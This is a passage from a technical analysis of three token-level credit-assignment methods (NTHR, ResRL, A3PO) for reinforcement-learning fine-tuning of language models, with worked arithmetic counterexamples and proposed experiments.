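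Tang and colleagues warn that performance can collapse if the extra weight is kept on too long. The effect in the ablation was much milder, and the version without fading was still 3.5 points better than the version with no extra weights. Their other evidence is the growing mismatch between the rollout and training software under heavier penalties.

### When similar steps are not sound

NTHR and ResRL, unlike A3PO, assume that a token in a failed response is probably worth protecting if it resembles part of a correct response. The direct evidence for this assumption comes from three responses in which Deng and colleagues highlight the tokens with high NTHR scores. In one about the graphs of a quadratic function, the correct steps score high and the words containing the mistake score low. In another, the model reached the right answer in the wrong format, and the answer scores high. The method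 works as intended in these examples, but three chosen responses can't show how often it does.

Cases where NTHR would fail are easy to construct. Suppose a response to the egg problem reads "12 − 4 = 8, and 8 × 3 = 24". The minus sign is the mistake, because it removes four eggs from every box instead of four in total. But a correct response also subtracts the four broken eggs, so the hidden states at the two minus signs may be similar. If the model gave the same probabilities at both positions and the inner product of the hidden states was 0.8, the wrong minus sign would score about 0.69. That is far above the threshold of 0.086 in the earlier example, so NTHR would reduce the penalty on the error.

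An error can also get a high score without looking like anything in the correct response, because of the squeezing effect. Suppose the model gives the plus sign a probability of 0.9 and the minus and multiplication signs 0.05 each. A correct response has the minus sign at this point and a failed one has the multiplication sign. The inner product of their prediction errors is

$$0.9^2 - 2 \times 0.95 \times 0.05 \approx 0.715$$

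The score is high because penalising the multiplication sign would mostly make the plus sign more likely and the minus sign less likely. As NTHR indicates, this penalty would hold back the correct response, even though the multiplication sign is an error. A high score therefore measures the side effects of a penalty rather than the quality of a step.

A more basic difficulty is that ResRL's residual can't distinguish a wrong token from the correct one at the point where a response goes wrong. In ResRL's derivation, a token's hidden state is the one from which the model predicts that token, so it depends only on the preceding text. If a correct and a failed response share the text "12 × 3 = 36, and 36", their hidden states for the next token are identical, and the wrong plus sign has the same residual as the correct minus sign. ResRL leaves out the factor that separates them, which is −0.44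 for the plus sign and +0.86 for the minus sign with the earlier probabilities.

If the software follows the derivation, ResRL can reduce the penalty on the first wrong token and apply it more fully to later tokens, once the hidden states have diverged. Using the state after the model reads each token would avoid this, but that state does not appear in the gradient the method is meant to control.

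Both methods can also go wrong because the checker accepts any response with the right final answer. The response "12 − 4 = 8, and 8 × 4 = 32" reaches the right answer through two mistakes that cancel out. If it is the group's only success, both methods judge the failures against it, so they protect the wrong subtraction in "12 − 4 = 8, and 8 × 3 = 24" even more.

Step-by-step labels would test these methods more directly than final accuracy does. Annotators could mark the first wrong step in many failed responses, and researchers could compare how much of the penalty each method removes before, at and after that step. They would also need a simple baseline, such as reducing the penalty on the first half of each response. Early steps are correct more often than late ones, so even a rule based only on position could appear to distinguish correct steps from wrong ones.

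### Protecting a step also favours it

Even if every protected step were correct, reducing its penalty would change what training optimises. If all eight responses share a step, the rewards and penalties on it cancel out under GRPO. If two of the eight succeed and NTHR halves the penalty on the step in all six failures, the sum rises from zero to +1.73, so training makes the step more likely.

A step that appears in one of the two successes and all six failures has a net weight of −1.73 under GRPO. Halving the penalty brings that weight to zero. NTHR therefore favours whatever the model already does in its correct responses, including an approach it usually fails to complete. This could help the model keep a good method it hasn't yet mastered, but it also weakens the evidence that another method works better.

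In ResRL, the reduced penalty partly offsets the reduced reward. If successes get a tenth of their usual weight and failures keep all of theirs, a step shared by all eight responses has a net weight of −3.12. With a penalty weight of 0.2, the net weight becomes −0.35. The reduced penalty therefore has a clearer purpose than protecting sound reasoning in general, because it reduces an imbalance that scaling down the successes creates.

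### Groups without a correct response

NTHR and ResRL compare failed answers with correct ones, so they have nothing to compare with when every answer in a group fails. NTHR's training set-up discards these groups. ResRL leaves their advantages unchanged, and under GRPO those advantages are zero. A3PO could still select tokens by probability, but it builds on DAPO, which also discards these groups.

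The number of responses sampled per problem therefore matters a lot. When the model's success rate on a problem is 10%, all eight of NTHR's responses fail 43% of the time. Lin and colleagues sample only four responses for mathematics, and at the same success rate all four fail 66% of the time. A wrong penalty can also do the most harm on problems this hard, because the model has so few correct solutions to lose.

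### Opposite instructions for the same token

The three methods treat several kinds of token in failed responses differently. The table applies to a mixed group at the start of training, when A3PO's extra weights are largest.

| Token in a failed response | NTHR | ResRL | A3PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain step that a correct response shares | Reduced penalty | Reduced penalty | Normal penalty |
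| Very confident step that a correct response shares | Normal penalty | Reduced penalty | Double penalty |
| Very confident mistake unlike anything in the correct responses | Normal penalty | Full penalty | Double penalty |
| Rare mistake where a correct response has another rare token | Reduced penalty | Reduced penalty | Normal penalty |

The methods conflict most sharply over confident steps that correct responses share, since ResRL cuts the penalty on these steps and A3PO doubles it. The difference may matter little in practice, because penalties barely change the logits of confident tokens. NTHR avoids the conflict because its score includes the prediction errors, so the score is close to zero for these tokens.

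The disagreement about correct responses has larger consequences. When two of eight responses are correct, GRPO gives each token in a correct response an advantage of +1.73. For an unlikely token, NTHR leaves this unchanged, ResRL reduces it to +0.17 and A3PO raises it to +3.46. An unlikely token's logit receives close to the largest push a given advantage can produce, so the twentyfold difference between ResRL and A3PO directly affects the model.

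ResRL and A3PO nevertheless both beat GRPO in their own experiments. The best treatment of a token may depend on the model and training settings, or some of the gains may come from changes largely unrelated to token choice, such as a different balance between successes and failures. Training the same model with each of the three selection rules, while keeping the total reward and total penalty equal, would distinguish these explanations.
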